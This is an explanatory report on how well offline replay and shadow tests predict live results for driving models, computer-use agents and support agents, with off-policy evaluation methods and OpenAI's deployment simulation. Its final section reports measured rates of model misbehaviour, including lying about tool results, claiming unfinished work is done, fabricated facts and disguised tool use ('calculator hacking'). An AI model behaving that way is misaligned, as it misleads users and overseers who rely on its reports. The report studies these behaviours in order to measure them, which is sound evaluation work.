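The two tests ranked three of the 28 pairs in opposite orders. Two of these pairs involve SafeDrive, which had the best scores for collisions, staying on the road and safety margin. It came third on NAVSIM and fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say the simulator penalizes as slow driving. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than the two methods that overtook it. The version of the driving score they used also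 reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. Chance may have contributed, since the reversed pairs are 6 to 9 points apart in the simulator and one model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

A correlation of 0.90 from eight methods is also imprecise. The usual approximation gives a range of roughly 0.55 to 0.98, and the ranges for progress and collisions overlap widely. The correlation is high largely because the three weakest methods came last in the same order on both tests. Among the top five alone, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.60, which is the more relevant figure for a company choosing between two good agents.

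Comparisons between versions of one system may be more reliable. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as data and computing power grew within one family of models. The pattern did not hold between families. By analogy, a shadow score may be better evidence of whether a new version of an agent improves on the last one than of which of two suppliers has the better agent.

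Even a score based on consequences depends on how others reacted in the recording. A plan that cuts sharply in front of another car can pass on NAVSIM because that car keeps to its recorded path, whereas in a simulator with reactive traffic it might brake or swerve.

### High scores on turns the models cannot make

Even a good ranking would not show how often a system succeeds when it acts alone. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ordinary turns at junctions. On recorded images of turns, 86% to 95% of the plans from four leading models passed a strict test. In three closed-loop simulators built from recordings of real drives, the same models completed only 9% to 68% of turns under a more lenient test. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time.

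The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model makes many plans during a turn and a few bad ones can ruin it. But the researchers also compared individual plans. When one model planned from positions on the human's path, its plans went outside a 1-metre corridor around that path in 2% to 3% of the images taken inside junctions, compared with 12% when it planned from positions it had reached itself. An open-loop test would therefore have understated this model's error rate by a factor of four or more.

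The errors that made turns fail were small. Gao and colleagues took 71 failed turns and rotated each of the model's plans by the angle at which the car deviated from the human's direction, typically 1 or 2 degrees. The car then finished 36 of the turns without incident. When they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, the car finished only 3. The models evidently planned reasonable turns but didn't correct enough for their own small deviations.

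Results also varied greatly between simulators. One model completed 68% of turns in one and 9% in another, and models generally did best in the simulator their developers had used. Some of the gap between the open-loop and closed-loop figures may therefore come from unfamiliar simulators rather than the models' mistakes.

### Step success on computers and phones

Agents that operate a computer look at the screen and then click, type or scroll. To measure step success offline, a tester shows the agent a screen from a recording of a person doing a task, along with the task description and the person's earlier actions, and asks for the next action. A click counts as right if it lands on the correct part of the screen, and typed text counts if it is close enough to what the person typed. In the online test, the agent carries out whole tasks in working software. This is closer to live use than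 a driving simulator is, because the software responds as it would to any user, though the test usually involves no customer.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline test built from 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS, with several valid actions accepted at each step. The paper compares agents' results on this test with their success on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a working Ubuntu computer, with a limit of 15 steps per task. Five of the agents have both scores.

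| Agent | Steps right offline | Tasks completed online |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

Agents with higher step success tended to have higher task success. The researchers describe the relation as a power law, meaning that task success grows as a fixed power of step success. Between the second and third agents, step success rose by 6 percentage points and task success increased sixfold, but between the third and fourth, task success fell slightly even though step success rose slightly.

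That small reversal may come from the training data. The OpenCUA agents had trained on recordings like those in the offline test, and the paper attributes part of their high offline scores to this match. An agent trained on a company's own case records could likewise score higher in a shadow run without improving as much at closing cases.

*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested phone agents on popular Chinese apps. Offline, a task counted as a success only if every action matched the human's. Online, the agents worked on real Android phones, and the language model GPT-4o judged whether they had completed each task.

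| Agent | Steps right offline | Whole tasks right offline | Tasks completed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three agents did better online than offline, and they ranked in the same order in both tests. Zeng and colleagues explain that an agent can return to an earlier screen and try again online, while one wrong step fails the task offline.

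The sizes of the increases are less reliable. The UItron agents had extra training before the online test, so only the UI-TARS-1.5-7B comparison avoids that difference. The online test also left out 23 of the 109 tasks because of automatic login problems. If UI-TARS had failed all 23 offline, its offline rate on the other 86 would have been about 37%, nearly as high as its online rate. That is an extreme case, and nothing suggests the omitted tasks were especially hard, but easier tasks could explain some of the increase. GPT-4o's grading may also have been more lenient than exact matching.

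A larger increase occurred on the web, where one agent's success rate rose from 12% offline to 36% when it ran on live websites.

### Why driving models fell and phone agents rose

The scoring rules explain part of the contrast. Exact matching has the same multiple paths problem as T-Tech's support desk, which pushes offline scores below online ones. For example, if the human reopened a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut, an agent that uses the history menu fails offline even though its route works. Accepting several actions per step, as the *OpenCUA* test does, reduces the problem, but the agent must still follow the recorded route. NAVSIM has less of this bias because it accepts any plan that makes progress without colliding or leaving the road.

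Whether the agent can undo an error matters at least as much. An agent using a phone can press the back button after a wrong step, but a car that has left the road at a junction has failed the turn. The contrast also appears within driving. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulators, four models completed 33% to 56% of turns but 87% to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road, where a car that drifts has room to steer back. The models and simulator were the same in both cases, so the ability to correct an error is a better explanation than any general difference between cars and software.

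Recovering from mistakes also takes steps, so the step limit affects how well offline scores predict online ones. Wang and colleagues expected their offline and online results to agree when the limit was low, because agents then have little chance to correct themselves. At 15 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2% of OSWorld tasks and OpenCUA-32B completed 29.7%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. At 50 steps, they completed 43.9% and 34.1%, a gap of almost 10 points. A company running a shadow test should therefore consider how many attempts its live agent will have before the customer gives up or a deadline passes.

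Another difference is that distance and exact matching measure resemblance to the human, while NAVSIM measures safe progress, which is closer to what the simulator scores. Most shadow dashboards report agreement with the human worker, so they resemble the measures that predicted driving results least well. A score closer to NAVSIM would measure whether each proposal moves the case towards a resolution without breaking a rule. That is harder to judge because it often depends on how the customer responds.

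These comparisons each cover only three to eight systems, and the computer-use agents date from 2025 and are weaker than current ones. When the systems differed widely in ability, open-loop scores usually separated the weakest from the rest. Among systems of similar quality, the order often changed in live tests, so a lead of one or two points in a shadow run is weak evidence that one agent will do better live.

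A step score also doesn't convert into a live success rate. UI-TARS-1.5-7B got 77.4% of steps right offline and completed 38.9% of its phone tasks, which took about five steps each in the human recordings. OpenCUA-32B got 79.1% of steps right and completed 29.7% of its desktop tasks. To learn how well its shadow score predicts live success, a company would need both shadow and live results from its own cases, and it can get the live results only by letting the agent act.

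## Can off-policy evaluation recover the missing outcomes from human records?

A company's past cases usually include some in which a worker did what the agent would have done, and those cases have outcomes. Off-policy evaluation uses such records, produced under one policy, to estimate the results of another. Researchers in reinforcement learning developed it for settings where trying out a new policy is expensive, risky or unethical. They call the policy that produced the records the behaviour policy (in a shadow run, the human worker's) and the policy they want to assess the evaluation policy (the agent's).

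For every point the human reached, the shadow run adds the agent's choice to the human records, but not the outcome of that choice. Off-policy methods need the choice to determine how much weight each human case gets, or which action's outcome to predict.

The methods work because workers handle similar cases in different ways. When one worker happens to act as the agent would, the result can help estimate the agent's outcome in similar cases where other workers acted differently.

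### Reweighting the human's cases

Suppose 1,000 customers report a missing parcel, half of them for a cheap order and half for an expensive one. Workers immediately refund 40% of the cheap orders and 10% of the expensive ones. The agent would immediately refund every order. An immediate refund satisfies 90% of customers with cheap orders and 60% of those with expensive ones, so the agent would satisfy 75% of customers overall.

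The records contain 200 immediate refunds for cheap orders and 50 for expensive ones. Of these 250 customers, 210 (84%) were satisfied. This figure is too high because workers mostly refunded cheap orders. Importance sampling corrects it by weighting each case by 1 divided by the probability that the worker would act as the agent would. Each refund for a cheap order gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and each refund for an expensive order gets 1/0.1, or 10. Each group then counts as 500 cases, and the estimated satisfaction rate is 75%.

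The same idea works over several steps. Write hₜ for the history at step t, aₜ for the action taken there, b(aₜ|hₜ) for the probability that the human takes it, and π(aₜ|hₜ) for the probability that the agent would. Let p stand for the probabilities of everything the environment does, such as the customer's replies and the carrier's reports. The probability that a human produces a given trajectory is

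p(opening) × b(a₁|h₁) × p(first response) × b(a₂|h₂) × p(second response) × …

The probability that the agent produces it is the same product with π in place of b. Dividing the second product by the first gives the importance weight, which is how much more or less likely the trajectory's actions are under the agent's policy than under the human's:

w = [π(a₁|h₁)/b(a₁|h₁)] × [π(a₂|h₂)/b(a₂|h₂)] × …

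If customers respond to an action in the same way whoever performs it, their reply to a given message after a given history has the same probability in both products. All the p terms then cancel, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how customers behave. The estimate is the average of w times the outcome over all recorded cases. It is right on average because multiplying each trajectory's probability under the human by its weight gives its probability under the agent.

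### When simple matching works

A company gets the misleading 84% if it keeps only the matching cases and averages them without weights. That method is sound if the recorded choices were random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied it to the news panel of Yahoo's front page. For some visitors, the site picked the highlighted article at random from about 20 candidates. To test a new selection rule, the researchers kept a logged visit only if the rule would have picked the article the visitor saw. Every article had the same chance of appearing, so these visits were a fair sample of all visits.

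They compared the results with those of a rule that was serving other visitors live during the same ten days in 2009. The offline and live click rates were very close, both for single articles and for each day as a whole. But to make the comparison, they had to count consecutive views of the same article as one. Live visitors kept seeing the same leading article, which probably made them less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group saw a changing selection. Even in this simple setting, what the system had shown a visitor earlier could affect the visitor's next response.

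With 20 candidates, matching also discards 19 of every 20 visits. Yahoo still had enough data because its log held about 40 million visits. If each case had involved five such choices, all made at random, only about 12 of 40 million cases would have matched on all five.

Support workers do not choose at random. They match a reasonable agent far more often than one time in 20, but the matches cluster in certain kinds of cases, so a company needs the weights.

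### How few cases keep any weight

If an agent always takes the same action in the same situation, and the worker takes that action with probability 0.8 at each step, then about 115 of 10,000 cases with 20 steps each will match the agent at every step. Each matching case has a weight of 1/0.8²⁰, or about 87. The rest have a weight of zero, because the agent would never have produced them. The table shows how many of 10,000 cases have a nonzero weight, and how large that weight is.

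| Chance per step that the worker takes the agent's action | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,987 cases, weight 1.7 | 3,585 cases, weight 2.8 | 1,285 cases, weight 7.8 |
| 90% | 3,487 cases, weight 2.9 | 1,216 cases, weight 8.2 | 148 cases, weight 68 |
| 80% | 1,074 cases, weight 9.3 | 115 cases, weight 87 | About 1 case, weight 7,500 |

With 80% agreement per step over 40 steps, the chance that no case matches is roughly one in four, and the estimate is then zero however well the agent performs. To get 115 matching cases of that length, the company would need about 870,000 records.

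Even with 115 expected matches, the estimate is rough. If the agent would resolve 70% of 20-step cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Part of this error comes from chance variation in the number of matches. If 120 cases matched instead of the expected 115, and all ended well, the estimated success rate would be 104%.

Weighted importance sampling removes this part of the error by dividing by the total weight of the matching cases instead of the number of records. The margin falls to about 8 points. The method introduces a small bias, which disappears as the number of records grows. But it cannot make up for a lack of matches. With a single matching case, it returns that case's outcome, so the estimated success rate is either 0% or 100%.

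Weights that vary between cases reduce precision further. In the earlier mix of routine and difficult cases, with 99% and 91% agreement per step, routine cases made up 84% of those that survived 20 steps. If these rates are the worker's chances of taking the agent's action, weighting restores the original mix by counting each difficult survivor 6.6 times and each routine one 1.2 times. But about 4,850 survivors then give only as much precision as about 2,560 equally weighted cases.

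Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a refinement that weights each reward or cost only by the steps that led to it. This helps with costs that arise early in a case, but a satisfaction rating at the end is still weighted by every step.

They also prove that a better estimator alone cannot solve the problem. When what happens next may depend on the whole history, as in a conversation, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least a sum with one term for each step. Each term is the average, over cases, of the squared weight so far times how much the next observation can change the expected outcome. In the 80% example, the average squared weight is 87 after 20 steps and 7,500 after 40. An unpredictable rating at the end of a 20-step case therefore adds 87 times as much variance as it would if the agent had handled the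 same number of cases live. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of estimators. Without further assumptions, the smallest achievable error generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Predicting outcomes instead

The direct method trains a model on the records instead of weighting them. The model predicts how a case will end if someone takes a given action after a given history and the agent handles everything afterwards. The estimate is the model's average prediction across all recorded cases, using the first action the agent would take from each case's opening.

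Fitted Q evaluation is one way to train such a model. In the simplest version, the model first learns to predict the result of the last action in each case. For the action before it, the training target is any immediate reward plus the model's prediction of the result if the agent chose the next action. This repeats back to the first step. A shadow log suits this method well because it already contains the agent's choice at each recorded state. The method also learns from every case, including those in which the worker never did what the agent would have done.

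The model's weakness is that it must predict the results of actions that workers rarely or never took. If workers had only refunded cheap orders, the model might predict 90% satisfaction for refunds on expensive orders too, and no record would show that the true figure was 60%. Jiang and Li warn that such errors are hard to measure from the data, which makes the model's estimates less credible.

The doubly robust estimator corrects the model's prediction with importance weights. Suppose a crude model predicts 80% satisfaction after any immediate refund, but in the records satisfaction was 10 points higher than predicted for cheap orders and 20 points lower for expensive ones. With the correct weights, both groups count equally, so the average error is −5 points and the corrected estimate is 75%. If the model had been right but the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the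 estimate would still have been right. The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two to be right, but it offers no protection when both are wrong. A company that used the crude model and gave every refund a weight of 4 would get 84% again.

Jiang and Li extended this estimator from single decisions to sequences by applying the correction at every step. On a simulated driving task of 100 steps, it was more accurate than importance sampling, weighted or unweighted. They also tested it on real records of emails to charity donors, with 22 steps per donor. These records contained no outcomes for the policies under test, so they fitted a simulator to the data and measured accuracy against that. A variant of the estimator did best, but it used a model of how donors' circumstances change, which Jiang and Li had built in the same way as the simulator. A company is unlikely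 to have such an accurate model of its customers.

### Pooling cases that reach the same state

The weights grow because they compare whole trajectories. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) compares single states instead. Its estimator weights each recorded step using two agent-to-human ratios, one for how often each would be in that state and one for how likely each is to take the recorded action there. This avoids multiplying ratios over all the earlier steps.

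They illustrate this with a ring of states where each move goes one place clockwise or anticlockwise. Say the human moves clockwise 80% of the time and the agent anticlockwise 80% of the time. Each step then has a ratio of 4 or 1/4, and the weight of a 20-step trajectory can reach about a trillion. But both visit every place on the ring equally often in the long run, so the ratio for states is 1 and no step has a weight above 4.

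The ratio for states is generally unknown, so the method estimates it from the records. It uses the fact that how often the agent visits a state depends on how often it visits the states that lead there and what it does in them. The description of each state must contain everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov property), and the human must have visited every state the agent would visit.

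With such a description, Kallus and Uehara found that the smallest achievable error generally grows only polynomially with length. Their companion paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), shows that if the rules of the process change over time, evaluation is feasible only when the two policies are similar. If the rules stay the same, a single long trajectory can be enough, even when the policies differ.

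A support case has no obvious description of this kind. Almost every full transcript is unique and can be reached by only one route, so the ratio for states is the same product of action ratios as before, and the weights still explode. A short summary, such as "trace complete, parcel lost, customer annoyed", would let many cases share a state, but it would leave out whether the agent had already promised a refund, which affects what the customer does next.

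### What human records leave out

All the weighting methods require overlap: the behaviour policy must sometimes take each action the evaluation policy would take. Company rules can prevent this. Suppose workers may never refund an expensive order immediately, while the agent always would. In the example of 1,000 customers, only the 200 refunds of cheap orders would then have any weight. The true satisfaction rate would still be 75%, but plain importance sampling would estimate 45%, because it counts the missing half of customers as failures, and the weighted form would estimate 90%, because it leaves them out.

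Averaging the weights can catch this particular failure, because they should average about 1 over all cases and here they average 0.5. The check is less useful for long cases, where the average also varies greatly by chance.

Consistent workers create the same problem. A worker who always acts the same way in the same situation is the easiest to imitate, but that worker's records can't be used to estimate the outcomes of other actions because they contain no examples of them.

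Even with overlap, the company must know how likely the worker was to take each action. Yahoo knew these probabilities because it had set them, and a company could do the same by randomising some decisions in live use. Ordinary human records show only what the worker did, so an analyst has to estimate the probabilities from similar cases, and the errors multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.80 at every step and the analyst estimates 0.75, the weight of a matching 20-step case is 3.6 times too large. The weighted form cancels out an error that is the same in every case, but not errors that differ between types of case.

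The hardest problem is hidden confounding, where a fact missing from the log affects both what the worker did and how the case ended. If the parcel records had left out the order's value, an analyst would see only that workers refunded 25% of the time. Every refund would get a weight of 4, and the estimate would return to 84%. A worker may also know from a phone call that a customer is about to leave, or from a colleague that a depot has flooded. Neither the analyst nor the agent in a shadow run would know this, because both rely on the log. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because the missing fact distorts both the weights and the predictions.

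*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly this error can grow. In its simplest example, a hidden coin toss decides whether a case ends well, whatever the worker does. The toss also makes the worker slightly more or less likely to choose action 1 at every step. The strength of this influence is Γ, the largest factor by which the toss can change the odds of an action.

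Suppose Γ is 2, so that the worker chooses action 1 about 59% of the time when the toss is favourable and 41% when it is not. An agent that always chooses action 1 would succeed in half of all cases. With one step per case, off-policy evaluation estimates its success rate at 59%. The estimate rises to 97% with 10 steps and 99.9% with 20, because a worker who chose action 1 at every step almost certainly had a favourable toss. Collecting more data makes these estimates more precise but does not correct the error.

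For example, support workers may tend to give small goodwill credits to friendly customers. If those customers leave good ratings with or without a credit, an agent that gave credits at every turn could look nearly perfect.

### The sepsis example

Researchers have faced these problems with treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. By 2018, several groups had used records from intensive care units to develop automated policies for giving drugs and other treatment. Such a policy needs offline evaluation before anyone tries it on patients, but the records omit much of what doctors know. Namkoong and colleagues learned from an emergency physician that the decision to give antibiotics on admission often depends on unrecorded factors that also affect whether the patient survives. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and so delay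 antibiotics. Patients who got antibiotics late may do worse partly because of heart failure, which would make early treatment look more effective in the records than it is.

The researchers argue that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden facts can influence every decision. They therefore study a milder case, in which hidden facts affect only the first decision and staff follow standard protocols afterwards. Under this assumption, they calculate the best and worst results a policy could have for a given Γ. An analyst can then raise Γ until the ranges for two policies overlap, and ask whether a hidden influence that strong is plausible.

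The method was tested on a sepsis simulator, where the true results could be known. A policy that gave antibiotics at the start did better than one that withheld them. The true Γ in the simulated data was 5, and the method could tell the two policies apart for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method that just adjusted the importance weights could do so only up to 1.75, which is too low to support the correct conclusion in this case.

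The experiment shows that the calculation works when its assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds in a real hospital. Even in these simulations, lack of overlap became a problem beyond about 10 steps. A support team that wanted to use the method would first have to ask its workers which decisions depend on things they don't write down. If only the first decision does, such as whether to treat a complaint as urgent, the method could give a useful range, but it could not if workers rely on unrecorded impressions throughout the conversation.

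### Messages that never repeat

Agents also write messages, and a worker almost never writes exactly what the agent would have written. Even if a worker would choose each word of a 50-word message with probability 0.9, given the words before it, the probability of writing the whole message is about 0.5%. Differences in wording that no customer would notice can therefore reduce a case's weight to almost zero.

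*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces exact matching with matching by meaning. Its method starts with human-rated responses from an older language model and unrated responses from a newer one. An AI judge scores both sets. Another program turns each prompt-response pair into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method gives more weight to the old responses that lie near the new ones. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new model, corrected by the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old responses.

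A shadow run produces suitable data for off-policy evaluation, namely human replies rated by customers and unrated agent drafts. Xiang and colleagues report that their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives on synthetic and real evaluation tasks. But it evaluates single responses and assumes that both models receive the same kinds of prompts. In a support case, the agent's first message would change the later prompts.

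Closeness in meaning can also mislead. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that two texts may lie close together even though one contains a "not" that changes everything that follows. In customer support, an example would be "Your refund is approved" and "Your refund is not approved."

A more common solution is to sort actions into coarse types, such as asking a question, tracing, refunding or replacing. Workers then repeat each type often enough for an analyst to estimate its probability. However, the estimate now describes an imaginary worker who chooses types of action as the agent does but carries them out as humans do. If the agent refunds at the right moment but explains it rudely or enters the wrong amount, the estimate won't be affected.

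Sorting can itself introduce errors. Liu, Xiong and colleagues give an example from a simulated household, where software converted each action an agent proposed into a permitted command. The agent proposed going to the garbage can, where it already was, so no permitted command matched exactly. The software matched by wording and sent it to a cabinet instead. The detour appeared in the record because the simulation carried out the command. In a shadow run, the agent's actions aren't carried out, so a similar error could go unnoticed.

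### One decision at a time

Human records are more useful for estimating what would happen if the agent made only one decision and a worker handled the rest of the case. The weight then involves a single step. If workers take the agent's action 80% of the time, about 8,000 of 10,000 cases keep some weight, and each counts only 1.25 times. If a company chose its set of action types well and logged what workers knew, it could estimate whether refunding at line 2 of the parcel case would have been better than tracing.

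Adding up such estimates does not give the agent's result for a whole case. Each estimate applies to a situation that human workers reached, with humans in charge afterwards, whereas a live agent would handle the whole case itself.

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied an even narrower question. They tested an AI health coach with seven students, who rated 280 of its turns. They sorted the coach's actions by tool (none, web search, running code or email) and style (concise or detailed), then estimated how other rules for choosing tools and styles would have scored. They explicitly treated each turn as a separate decision and made no claim about a rule's value over a whole conversation.

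The behaviour policy was itself a language model, but its action probabilities still had to be reconstructed from the log. These estimates were off by an average of about 16 percentage points for the choice of tool and about 5 for style.

Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlapped, and the total depended heavily on how the researchers combined its parts. When they reported the objective measure and user satisfaction separately, always using a tool scored slightly worse than never using one on both. They note that the separate figures use different weights and methods and don't add up to the total.

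The average also hid large differences between users. The estimates suggested constant tool use would be harmful on both measures for people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users across four such groups, too few to establish this. But it shows that even single-turn estimates can be fragile, and that a rule that looks best on average may be bad for some customers.

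### A test on whole tasks

The study by Liu, Xiong and colleagues is a more demanding test because its agents complete whole tasks in several steps. They collected trajectories from one language model and tried to rank others without running them. The tasks were answering questions by searching, carrying out science experiments in a text game, doing simulated household chores and shopping on a mock website.

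The researchers' own method, ADWM, is a form of the direct method. It uses the recorded trajectories to train a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The agent under evaluation then interacts with the world model, turn by turn, until the task ends. The researchers compared ADWM with five standard estimators, and ran the agents in the real environments to find the agents' true scores.

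To get policies of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. Five of the six settings therefore had only five policies each, and the sixth had ten because it used two agents. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimates and the true scores.

| Method | Mean over six settings | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 and +0.21 |
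| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 and +0.40 |
| Direct method, simple version | −0.07 | −0.45 and 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 and +0.82 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 and +0.97 |
| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 and +0.90 |

Importance sampling failed as theory predicts. When half the actions were random, the importance weights spanned about 16 orders of magnitude in the science game and 30 in the household environment. On the question-answering task, where true scores lie between 0 and 1, the doubly robust estimator produced values as large as 6 × 10²⁰. The weighted form avoided such extreme values, but a single trajectory often dominated its estimate. It matched or beat ADWM in three settings, which the researchers attribute to accidental ties caused by computer rounding.

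The comparison is less fair to the prediction methods. The simple direct method estimated the value of the states in the records without considering what the new agent would do in them, so it could not distinguish the five versions of an agent. Fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent would take whichever action the model rated best, instead of using the agent's actual choices. A shadow log contains those choices, so a company could run fitted Q evaluation better than this study did.

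The ranking task was also easy in one respect. Random actions usually make an agent worse, so any estimate that falls as the share of random actions rises will score well. An earlier version of fitted Q evaluation produced such estimates by construction and scored about +0.9 in every setting until the researchers corrected it. A high correlation in this test is therefore weak evidence that a method could rank two competent agents. ADWM's +0.81 in the ten-policy setting is somewhat stronger evidence, because ADWM had to compare versions of two different agents there.

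With so few policies, the results are also uncertain. In one household setting, the 95% interval for ADWM's correlation ran from −0.91 to +1.00. In the other, five repetitions with different random seeds gave correlations of −0.50, +0.90, +1.00, −0.30 and +0.80. The reported +0.80 came from averaging the estimates across repetitions before calculating the correlation.

ADWM's estimates were also far from the true scores. In that second household setting, the unmodified agent completed 25% of tasks and the fully random agent completed none, but ADWM gave them scores of 0.792 and 0.778. A company that read 0.778 as a success rate would expect the random agent to complete more than three-quarters of its cases. Liu, Xiong and colleagues say that their study measures ranking, not the accuracy of the scores.

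Human records would probably be harder to use. The behaviour policies in this study were language models whose probabilities the researchers could calculate, at least approximately, and the environments were programs that responded only to the agent's commands. The study didn't involve workers who knew things the log left out or customers who had to be persuaded or calmed down. For their own setting, the researchers suggest ranking candidates offline, then running the best ones, or those hardest to tell apart, in the real environment.

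## How well has replaying real conversations predicted behaviour after release?

OpenAI has compared replay results with live results on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models reply to recorded ChatGPT conversations and used the share of bad replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release. They then measured the share of bad replies in live traffic in the same way. They call the method deployment simulation, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it among the company's current methods.

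### One reply per conversation

The researchers took conversations between users and a model already in use, and picked user messages at random. They deleted everything after each chosen message and had the candidate model write the next reply. Each test ended with that reply, so it was never followed by a recorded user message that had been written in response to a different reply.

A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims about what a tool had returned. The share of replies it flagged was the forecast. After release, GPT-5 Thinking used the same instructions to check real replies from the new model.

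Using one grader throughout makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's errors. If the grader misses a certain type of lie both before and after release, the forecast still looks accurate. For misbehaviour such as deception, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, so the method depends on models continuing to reason openly.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the main results apply more to ordinary chat than to office work.

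The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved their system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The April forecasts, which are the main ones for GPT-5.4, were therefore blind.

### Forecasts against live rates

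The researchers compared replay with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already relied on for release decisions. These prompts are real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts.

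Those percentages are 12 and 7 out of 13 changes, all in disallowed content such as hate or violence. Three of the 13 concerned extremist content. Neither model produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts, so the prompts gave no prediction, which the study counted as a miss. Replay got all three right, but from rates of 1 or 2 per 100,000, which means only a few flagged replies in each sample. On the other ten changes, replay was right nine times and the prompts seven. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, replay predicted 84% of the larger changes.

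OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared the forecast rates with the rates after release, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases. The correlation over these 60 pairs was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, for example forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true number is 10.

The correlation is limited evidence of the value of replay, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that roughly reflects this will correlate well with the live rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the live rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

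| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, and that forecast would have been valuable. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

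Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would predict better than assuming that rates would not change, but the results did not support it. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates were more stable.

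At the time of release, though, a company has only the forecasts and doesn't know which rates will change. For eight kinds of misbehaviour, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The live rate then moved in the predicted direction for five of them and in the opposite direction for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

The researchers also ran an automated search through the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. A retrospective run on GPT-5.1 showed that the search would have found calculator hacking before release. That was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, so the evidence that the search works comes from one case.

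Replaying conversations cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A company with a smaller shadow run can reliably detect only more common failures. For example, if an agent makes 10,000 proposals and none is a forbidden refund, the true rate of such refunds could still be about 3 in 10,000.

### Old conversations or an unfaithful test environment

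A replay forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the test environment doesn't behave like the live product. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, now on conversations taken from its own live traffic. Call the original forecast F, the result of this second replay S, and the live rate L. Then

F/L = (F/S) × (S/L)

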